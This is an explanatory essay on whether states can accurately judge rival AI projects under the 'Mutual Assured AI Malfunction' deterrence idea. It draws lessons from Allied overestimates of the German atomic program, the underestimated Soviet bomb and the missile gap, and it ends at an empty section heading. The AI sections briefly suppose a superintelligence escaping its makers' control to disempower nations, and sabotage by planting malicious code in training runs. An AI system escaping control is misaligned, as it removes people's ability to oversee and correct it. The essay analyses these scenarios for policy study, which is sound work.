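# Misperception, intelligence failure and false alarms in AI deterrence

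## Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage, and two ways to misjudge a rival

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would surpass humans in nearly every domain. Some strategists expect that the first state to control such a system would become too powerful for any rival to resist. A few of them also expect that a rival that feared it was losing would sabotage the leading state's project before then, with cyberattacks at first and perhaps with missiles later. If the leading state foresaw this, they argue, it would hold back. Deterrence of this kind depends on one government judging from outside how far another country's AI developers have come. Governments have made similar judgments about atomic bombs, missiles and chemical weapons, and they have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals.

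### Why a lead in AI might be decisive

Strategists call the feared outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the state that holds it. The usual argument is that AI systems might do AI research themselves. If one developer automates this research, better systems speed it up, it yields better systems sooner, and a small lead can widen fast. The result would be a capability jump, a rapid gain in AI ability. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), adds that chip production and algorithms both have many orders of magnitude of growth left, so the process need not stall early. The leading state could then hamper its rivals' AI work while it turned its lead into economic, industrial and finally military superiority.

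Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the military claim earlier and with little hedging. In "The Free World Must Prevail," part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a country can fall behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles without upsetting the balance of power, but not on superintelligence.

There are decent reasons to doubt this. One is that a state may still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and Delaney thinks that even exotic attempts to disable an arsenal would probably miss part of it, which could leave dozens of warheads to fire back. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, raises a more mundane doubt. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of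 tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence more cheaply than it could get them by other means, and it might sometimes fail.

Deterrence, though, depends on what the lagging state believes. Delaney's subjective estimate is that there is about a 70 percent chance China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. China could fear this even if the American government were not hostile, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control could disempower both countries.

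### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper gave the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had much reason to attack first. The two are less alike than their names suggest. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to overlook, whereas sabotage under MAIM comes before the harm, while the dangerous AI is still a research project.

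Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States cast as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything close to it.
2. Given that expectation, China will attack American AI development.
3. Given such attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

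The roles could be reversed, and Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage. The attacks might begin with hacking of training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and unattributed damage to cables or grid connections. They could escalate to assassinations of researchers, then to conventional missile strikes, and finally to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it, and estimates about a 25 percent chance that threats and attacks together slow AI development by six months or more.

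Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that MAIM already describes the situation among the AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy, and that governments should work to keep it stable. Jason Ross Arnold, who finds the framework valuable but fragile, summarizes the measures this would take in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025): rivals would talk to each other and verify claims, develop better means of sabotage, site data centers where a strike would not kill civilians, and watch one another's projects.

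Monitoring matters more than its place in that list suggests. A threat deters only if the other side can escape it by behaving well. Suppose a state holds back from racing and its rival, misreading the evidence, sabotages its data centers anyway. Other states would learn that restraint doesn't protect them, and might as well race. Now suppose a state races and its rival fails to notice. The rival doesn't carry out its threat, and a government that expects to go unnoticed has little reason to fear it. So errors of observation lead to the wrong response at the time and also weaken the incentive for restraint that the whole scheme depends on.

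### What a state has to estimate before it strikes

A state that intends to carry out the threat must first know that there is a project to attack. AI Frontiers reports that at least a dozen laboratories are developing frontier models in the United States alone, each of them somewhat decentralized. A government might also run a secret project while its companies' public projects drew attention.

A state may also misjudge what a rival's project is for, because large data centers train advanced models but also run chatbots and other commercial software. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to develop ways of telling destabilizing projects from acceptable use, so that nobody would attack a data center running consumer services. Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could make this distinction both accurately and in time.

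Suppose the project exists and its purpose is plain. How close is it to a capability jump? There may be no good moment at which to ask. Delaney points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, and that getting somewhere a week before China would not hand the United States supremacy. What counts is the size of the gap. Automated AI research looks like a natural red line, but it too would come on by degrees, and a leader could enlarge its training runs in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a war. CNAS sorts the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it alone, and both have it. It then concedes that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival turns out to be neither discrete nor observable. A plan to act when a rival is "on the cusp" is not much use to a government that cannot tell where the cusp is. (Arnold names four separate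 obstacles to observing AI progress, from poor proxies to the dangers of espionage itself.)

How much time officials think they have also shapes their advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on a series of exercises that the research organization RAND ran on the arrival of AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended in turn on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have meant bypassing the government's ordinary procedures. The exercises cannot show what a real cabinet would do, but they suggest that two advisers with the same intelligence reports might disagree about a strike because they define AGI differently.

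Finally, a state must estimate whether a strike would stop the project. Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, is currently concentrated and fairly easy to damage. But Delaney notes that a determined government might continue in hardened underground data centers or spread the training across many sites. Because a trained model is a file, copies may also be stored elsewhere. However, such defenses take time and money to build, and a saboteur might not need to destroy much. Planting malicious code in a training run, or even believably claiming to have done so, could leave the leader unable to trust its own models in military use.

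A strike makes sense only if all of these judgments are correct, and each one adds a chance of error. A government might be 80 percent sure that the project exists, 80 percent sure of its purpose if it exists, 80 percent sure that a jump is near if the purpose is as feared, and 80 percent sure that an attack would work if all of that is true. Each assessment is confident, but the chance that all four are right is about 41 percent. These figures are illustrative, and a government with a well-placed source might do much better.

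### Overestimates and underestimates

An overestimate, or false positive, is a judgment that a rival is further along or more dangerous than it is. An underestimate, or false negative, is a judgment that the rival is less far along than it is. A false alarm is narrower than an overestimate. It is a specific warning that an attack or a breakthrough is under way when it is not, so a government can overestimate a rival for years without a false alarm.

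In AI Frontiers, Arnold gives an example of each error. In his example of an overestimate, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that Chinese developers are surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington set sabotage plans in motion, and China may retaliate. In his example of an underestimate, American spy agencies fail to detect that a Chinese laboratory is using a powerful new architecture (the model's basic design). The United States does nothing, and China reaches superintelligence first.

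In both stories, the Americans may have counted the chips correctly. In the chip story, they misjudge what the chips are for. In the architecture story, the count falsely reassures them because the advance lies in something they were not counting. The same evidence could lead a state to make both mistakes at once, sabotaging the cloud service while the new architecture went ahead in another city.

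Waiting for better information is also risky. Arnold describes a fearful superpower that sees signs its rival is on the verge of a breakthrough. It can wait for clearer evidence, but it may lose everything if the signs were right. Or it can attack, and accept retaliation and escalation as the lesser evil. If leaders believe that missing a breakthrough would be fatal, they will be tempted to act on the kind of thin evidence that produces overestimates.

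### Capability and intention, prevention and pre-emption

Intelligence analysts distinguish estimates of capability, or what a rival can do or soon could, from estimates of intention, or what it wants to do. With AI, the two can suggest different levels of threat. According to AI Frontiers, all the major American laboratories have declared AGI or superintelligence to be their goal, while China's top laboratories speak of the national aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Judged by declared aims alone, the American projects should be more alarming, but a Chinese developer might still reach AGI or superintelligence, either on purpose or by following a commercial path that led there.

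Good intentions would not reassure a rival for long. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it, because even a confrontation it was certain to win could bring losses, and it might gain more from trade. Delaney considers whether the United States could credibly promise such restraint in advance, perhaps by writing into its AI systems' governing rules that they must never help to overthrow a foreign government. But the ordinary pressures that make states keep their promises would stop working once the United States had the advantage, so a cautious rival would discount the promise and prepare for what the United States would be able to do.

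That is the reasoning behind a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack forestalls an assault the attacker believes is imminent. A government that fears an assault can look for preparations, such as troops moving to a border, but one considering a preventive attack must forecast what the rival will be able to do and how it will then behave. Writers on AI deterrence do not always distinguish the two terms. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, and Delaney both sometimes use "preemptive" for sabotage of a project still under development.

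MAIM is designed to be preventive, but it could lead to pre-emptive attacks. In the spiral Arnold describes, one side thinks its rival believes it is close to superintelligence. It expects the rival to attack for that reason, so it concludes that it should attack first. The rival can follow this reasoning and has the same motive to move early. This can happen even if neither side is near superintelligence, as long as each overestimates how alarmed the other is.

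### Strikes as a subject of open discussion

Data centers are already military targets. Analysts told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States and Iran had both attacked them in the Persian Gulf during that year's conflict. One center that was hit handled banking transactions and was reportedly the main channel for paying Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Guard reportedly threatened the Stargate AI data center in the United Arab Emirates if Iran's electricity grid was bombed. These attacks and threats are poor precedents for MAIM in one respect, because the reported motives were money and retaliation, and nobody had to estimate how close a data center was to superintelligence.

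The executive summary of *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from CNAS, makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how the country might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, to open diplomatic channels with China, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The summary does not mention bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* does, and it quotes the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes raises the possibility that China makes a "surprise technological breakthrough". According to the article, a state in the weaker position could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration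 or cyberattack, and cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Despite its headline, the article lists missiles and bombs last, as the "most dangerous" option with the highest risk of escalation.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reacted more sharply. Its editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and accused the think tank of floating a "preemptive strike". In the terms used above, a strike to keep China from reaching AGI would be preventive rather than preemptive, since it would not forestall an imminent attack. The editorial also stressed the think tank's ties to official Washington and warned that its ideas could become policy. That warning is an estimate of US intentions based on a published paper and its lead author's résumé, and it could overstate or understate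 the threat.

At an online event the week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify a strike.

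## The German and Soviet atomic programs: one overestimated, one underestimated

The Allies attacked Germany's atomic research during the Second World War because they thought it was much further along than it was. In 1949 the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb almost four years before the date American analysts considered most likely. Some of the same people worked on both problems. Commander Eric Welsh, the British intelligence officer who planned the 1943 sabotage of a heavy-water plant in Norway, later led the British office that tracked the Soviet program, according to an internal CIA history.

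### Why the Allies feared a German bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, obtained the first clear evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and a strong chemical industry. Physicists who had fled Hitler for Britain and the United States knew how good their former colleagues were, and could easily imagine what they themselves would be doing in Heisenberg's place. Little news came out of Germany, but they could attribute that to secrecy.

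The firmest evidence concerned heavy water, which is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor with enough of it can run on natural uranium. Such a reactor produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Very pure graphite also works, but German researchers had given up on graphite after trying an impure form of it.

That left them dependent on one supplier of heavy water, Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork in southern Norway. In January 1940 the German chemical firm IG Farben, a part owner of Norsk Hydro, ordered 100 kilograms a month, but the plant could make only about 10. French agents removed the entire stock, 185 kilograms, before Germany invaded Norway that April. Under the occupation, output rose to about 5 kilograms a day by 1942.

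The Allies were right that German scientists wanted heavy water for a reactor, but they could not see what the German leadership had decided to do with the research. According to the weblog post *Norwegians Killing Innocents, and No WMD in Germany* (2005), the historian Mark Walker traces the absence of a German Manhattan Project to a decision in early 1942. As another weblog, Digital Survivors, summarizes it, the Germans saw that a bomb was possible but doubted that they could finish one soon. They spent their money on tanks and planes and put the nuclear work under civilian control.

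### Vemork and the ferry Hydro

Every Allied attack on Vemork came after that decision. In November 1942 two gliders carrying British engineers crashed short of the plant, and 41 men died in the crashes or were killed by the Gestapo. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos entered the basement through a cable tunnel and blew up the heavy-water cells, destroying more than 500 kilograms of heavy water. Nobody died, and the Germans had repaired the plant by April.

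The Americans then sent 143 heavy bombers to attack the plant on 16 November 1943. They dropped 711 bombs, at least 600 of which missed. The raid killed 21 civilians and left the heavy-water equipment intact under seven stories of reinforced concrete. According to a PBS documentary on the attacks, the plant's main product was ammonia, which Germany needed for fertilizer and explosives. The target therefore had some military value regardless of what became of the atomic research.

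The Germans expected more raids and decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. Part of the route was across Lake Tinn on a railway ferry, the Hydro. A Norsk Hydro engineer working with the resistance delayed the shipment to a Sunday, when fewer people would be aboard. On 20 February 1944 a bomb in the keel sank the ferry in 430 metres of water, killing 14 Norwegian crew and passengers and four German soldiers. The saboteurs had expected deaths, and Lewis writes in *Dangerous Water* that they were willing, on orders from London, to sacrifice their countrymen.

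The cargo was much less useful than they feared. It held about 500 kilograms of heavy water, mostly in barrels diluted to one percent or less, whereas a working reactor would have needed about five tons. The naval historian Eric Grove nevertheless told the Telegraph that the loss stopped the German reactor program "in its tracks", a remark repeated in The Times of Israel's *Program examines drowned boat that halted Nazi nuke program*. His evidence is what German participants said after the war, and sabotage was a convenient explanation for their failure. Even if he is right about the reactor, historians generally agree that Germany was a long way from a bomb, and would have been even with all the heavy water Vemork could produce.

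### What the Alsos mission found

The Allies learned this from Alsos, a secret mission that followed the front-line troops across Europe in search of the German project. In Strasbourg in November 1944 its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The following April, in a cave beneath a church in the small town of Haigerloch, the mission found a single experimental reactor that German scientists had never got to work. (The belief in a near miss has lasted all the same. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an article by a CIA historian, has Heisenberg on the verge of building one when the Americans captured him, which is hard to square with Haigerloch.)

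Sources disagree about whether the Allies should have known, when they attacked, that the German program was small and civilian. Dave Wark, a physicist quoted by Digital Survivors, blames the Allies for "a critical intelligence failure". He says German scientists were telling journalists in cafes about their work, and the Allies made little effort to find out more. ProMare's *Hitlers Sunken Secret*, from a group that explored the wreck of the ferry, says the Allies had no way of knowing. Wark is probably right that they could have learned more. But it's doubtful that cafe talk would have reassured them, because a German deception would also have spread the rumor that Germany had given up.

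The commando raid of February 1943 is still easy to defend. Britain was already at war with Germany, so the raid could not start a war. It risked a handful of volunteers, and if the fear had been justified, a delay of some months might have mattered a great deal. The attack on the ferry is harder to defend, because Norsk Hydro employees were helping the saboteurs and Britain could in principle have found out how weak the mixture was before ordering an attack that would kill civilians.

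Correcting the estimate of the German program changed little. Fear of Germany had helped start the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, but the project continued after the evidence was found at Strasbourg and tested its first weapon in July 1945.

### The American estimates of the Soviet bomb

American analysts began forecasting a Soviet bomb in 1946. The declassified estimates give these dates:

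| Date of estimate | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The third row comes from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Harry Truman from the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter. He called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Steury observes that the American projections had become more precise but less accurate over the years. The British came closer, predicting in July 1948 that the Soviets would have a bomb by January 1951.

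The Soviet test came ten months before the earliest date the CIA had considered possible and nearly four years before the date it had considered most probable, mid-1953. Officials measured the error from the earlier date. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the CIA had been off by "a few months", and the committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 estimate. CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), an internal memorandum from the same month, compares the test with the earliest possible date and omits the most probable one.

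### Uranium ore and a shipment of calcium

The estimated dates were late mainly because analysts thought the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States and its allies controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium. The Soviets had to use ore containing as little as one or two percent. Prewar geological surveys suggested that they had little even of that, and Western export controls were supposed to stop them from getting processing equipment. Analysts did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

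They did have evidence that their figures were wrong. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was producing very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, at least seventy times the American production rate of three to five tons a year. There was no plausible non-nuclear use for so much. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of the calcium going to a Soviet uranium factory, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

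The analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and that they seemed to be building two large reactors for plutonium. At that rate, all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had would have run out in under four years. The analysts concluded that the program could not be that big, though they could have concluded that the reserves were larger than the surveys implied. They reported that the program was "not proceeding well".

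Steury reports that Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, attributed the error to hubris. Steury himself suggests that analysts trained as physicists and engineers trusted geological data over a secret source. But the geological figures were also a guess, based on old surveys of a closed country.

By July 1948 the assumption that the Soviets were short of uranium was weakening. Hillenkoetter reported in his memorandum to Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet reserves had been too low. The CIA therefore raised its forecast of the 1955 Soviet stockpile to as many as 20 bombs if the first came in 1953 and 50 if it came in 1950. It also moved the earliest possible date for the first bomb from 1951 to mid-1950. But it settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, even though the main argument for a date that late was scarce uranium. Military intelligence, the State Department and the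 Atomic Energy Commission agreed, but they relied on much the same evidence.

The July 1949 estimate drew on better intelligence but still underestimated the Soviet program. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a covering note that "positive reliable intelligence" now supported what had been educated guesses. The Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program, and if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* points out that pure graphite was the alternative, but Arneson reported that there were not even "low grade rumors" of the Soviets making or importing it. They were making it, and their plutonium reactor had been running for a year. The Americans had also spotted what looked like a finished plutonium extraction plant, but Arneson thought the Soviets might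 have built it before they had anything to extract. Because military planners wanted to be safe, the analysts had even tried to err on the side of alarm by assuming that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

### The American timetable

With so little direct evidence, American analysts measured Soviet progress against their own country's. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, which put them where the Americans had been in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months from there to their first test. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

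Steury considers American experience a bad guide to the Soviet program, but the dates suggest a slightly different problem. The first Soviet reactor started up in late 1946, according to doc.surf's *Soviet atomic bomb project*, and the test followed about 32 months later, almost exactly the American pace. The analysts had counted from a date some five months too late, and then treated the American pace as a worst case. The match may be partly luck, since the Soviets had worse ore and a ruined country but also several advantages that the Americans had lacked. They knew that a bomb could work, they could read the official American account published in 1945, and they had spies and German specialists. They were also building on earlier work. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that their Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee in April 1940.

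Until at least July 1950, the CIA did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project, even though the British had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs months earlier for passing them bomb secrets. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without espionage, still about two years or more before the date the CIA thought most probable. Undetected espionage can therefore explain why the test came before the CIA's earliest date, but only part of the larger error in its most probable date.

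### Divided responsibility

The Soviet bomb was also not the main concern of any part of US intelligence. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on Soviet atomic energy. Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent. The office's physicists, the clandestine officers who had the calcium reports, a joint committee of six agencies, and the Air Force each handled part of the problem. Months before the Soviet test, a review committee complained of a "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence.

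The extent of the US underestimate became clear in September 1949. On September 9, Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis (Burr, 2019, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*). On September 20, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

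### How air sampling detected the test

Hillenkoetter had learned of the radioactivity through a separate system. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, had given the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions. By the spring of 1949 aircraft were making routine flights with filters that trapped dust from the atmosphere. On 3 September one of them picked up radioactive traces on a flight from Japan to Alaska. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

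After 111 false alarms, the government wanted independent confirmation before going to the president. More aircraft collected samples. The Navy tested rainwater it had been gathering in Alaska and Washington, D.C., and the British sent up special flights north of Scotland. Fission leaves radioactive fragments that decay at different known rates, so a chemist can use what remains to work out when they formed. A private laboratory and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory both found recent fission products. The Air Force concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. (Burr relies here on Jeffrey Richelson and other historians who read key reports before the Truman Library withdrew them from its open files.) On 23 September Truman announced, in his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), that the government had evidence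 of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union.

The Soviets had no idea that the Americans could detect a nuclear test by collecting its debris on filters. But the filters could not detect a program before its first test. Until then, when a warning would have been most useful, the US government had to rely on analysts and their uranium figures. After the test, the CIA could easily reason backward. In October it inferred that the Soviets must have had a plutonium reactor running since about October 1948, only a few months after the reactor had actually started.

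### The hydrogen bomb and talk of preventive war

After underestimating the Soviets, American officials quickly began to overestimate them. By 5 October the Air Force was projecting that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

In January 1950 Truman ordered work to go ahead on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. In April an interagency report, NSC 68, called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr adds that the Soviet atomic bomb made Stalin bolder and helped persuade him to support North Korea's invasion of the South that June.

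Some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. NSC 68 considered a preventive war and rejected it, partly because it was doubtful that atomic strikes alone would force the Soviets to surrender. It's not obvious that a better forecast would have helped. A government that believed in 1948 that its monopoly had one year left would have had more reason to attack than one that thought it had five. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disavowed the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

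## The missile gap, 1957–1961

Once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, American analysts had to estimate how many aircraft and missiles it could use to deliver them, and they started with bombers. In July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber, and Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. Analysts projected future output from the factory's floor space, which they measured on captured German photographs, and from an American rule about how production speeds up with practice. They also assumed that the factory ran two shifts and that the Soviets would build a second factory. By 1956 they were forecasting 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan adds that, according to American targeting studies, the Soviets would need roughly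 that many to attack the United States. CIA economists corrected the forecast by reading tail numbers. The last two digits ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with nothing in between, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviets announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The American agencies dropped their high bomber forecasts. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence in effect kept its figure of 500 and applied it to ICBMs instead of bombers.

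The wording of CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a special estimate from December 1957, partly supports him. The estimate "arbitrarily defined" ten missiles as a first operational capability and 500 as a substantial one. It judged that the Soviets could probably have 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a CIA briefing paper, puts the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. So 500 was an arbitrary threshold, and the analysts had estimated how quickly the Soviets could reach it if they tried.

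Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviets had a working long-range missile, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead between continents. It was much weaker evidence that they could or would deploy hundreds. Their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed enormous support facilities. Its very cold propellant could not stay in the missile for long, which is a serious drawback in a weapon, though it hardly matters for a space launch planned weeks ahead. The Soviets eventually deployed the SS-6 at only one operational location.

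### The forecasts and the actual force

Each year the agencies set out their joint forecast in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), with dissents in footnotes. The figures below are for ICBM launchers and come mostly from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last forecasts are from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an edited text of the September 1961 NIE.

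| Date of estimate | Main forecast, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Main forecast, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | – | 91 | – |

The agencies could not agree on a forecast in August 1960, so this report uses the CIA's as the main one. The Army and Navy came closest that month, predicting 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, but that was still more than ten times too many. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was about right.

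### Too few tests and no launch sites

The first sign of a problem with the missile gap estimates was that the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests by the summer of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the agency's staff were misleading him and that the true number was much higher. An interagency committee looked for additional tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's Air Force sources had been counting shorter-range missiles too.

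Lanphier was right that the test count and the forecast were hard to reconcile. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had made six could hardly be about to deploy a hundred. He inferred that the test count was wrong. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong instead. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts noted that the Soviets had carried out 15 tests since its last meeting, rather than the 20 to 30 it had expected. The panel called the pace "deliberate" but still thought that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

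In the spring of 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that deploying 500 ICBMs would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of such an effort. Air Force officers replied that the agencies were missing it, which was hard to refute because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and missiles, gave briefings claiming that ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

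The CIA kept forecasting hundreds of launchers because, according to Parkinson and Potter, the Soviets were still testing the SS-6, and analysts took this to mean that they would deploy it widely. The analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided, probably in about 1958, to field only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

### What the Soviets could build and what they would build

In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, said in January 1960 that there was no gap, explaining that the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles to a hearing to explain why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles insisted that the forecast had come down mainly because the CIA had better evidence.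 The hearing was rough, probably because officials had lowered the estimate and changed the method at the same time, which made it look as though they had chosen the method to get the lower estimate.

A military planner may reasonably want to know the largest force a rival could have. But in 1957 the analysts had estimated only how fast the Soviet Union could build missiles, and readers treated that as a forecast. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked for estimates that gave both the largest possible force and the probable one.

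### Budgets, the Gaither report and the 1960 election

The Air Force had an obvious stake in a high estimate, because more Soviet missiles meant more targets for American bombers and missiles, and more American losses to allow for in a surprise attack. Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to gain from them. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates. According to Kaplan, few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took these low estimates seriously, partly because of that rivalry and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Budget interests predict the order of the services' estimates quite well, but they do less to explain the CIA's forecast for mid-1961, which was more than thirty times too high even though the CIA had no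 missile force to pay for.

People outside the intelligence agencies had little chance of noticing how weak the missile estimates were. The Gaither committee, a group of private experts, gave President Eisenhower a secret report in November 1957 that stressed how vulnerable SAC's bases were to surprise attack. Kaplan writes that its members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile figures. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against Soviet attacks with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. After 1958 they saw only the Air Force's numbers, so they didn't know that some agencies expected 50.

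Eisenhower was more skeptical. In 1958 he had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, and what he learned made him more willing to resist claims of a missile gap. But he could not tell critics such as Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, about the secret U-2 flights, so Symington and other Democrats heard him deny the danger without saying how he knew. The gap became a major theme of John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, as NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981) recalls, when newspapers were crediting the Soviets with hundreds of launchers.

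The demand for an answer also helped to end American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which stopped after the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. His planned route would have taken him over suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Photographs of Yur'ya might have shown that the Soviets were preparing a different missile.

### Khrushchev's bluff

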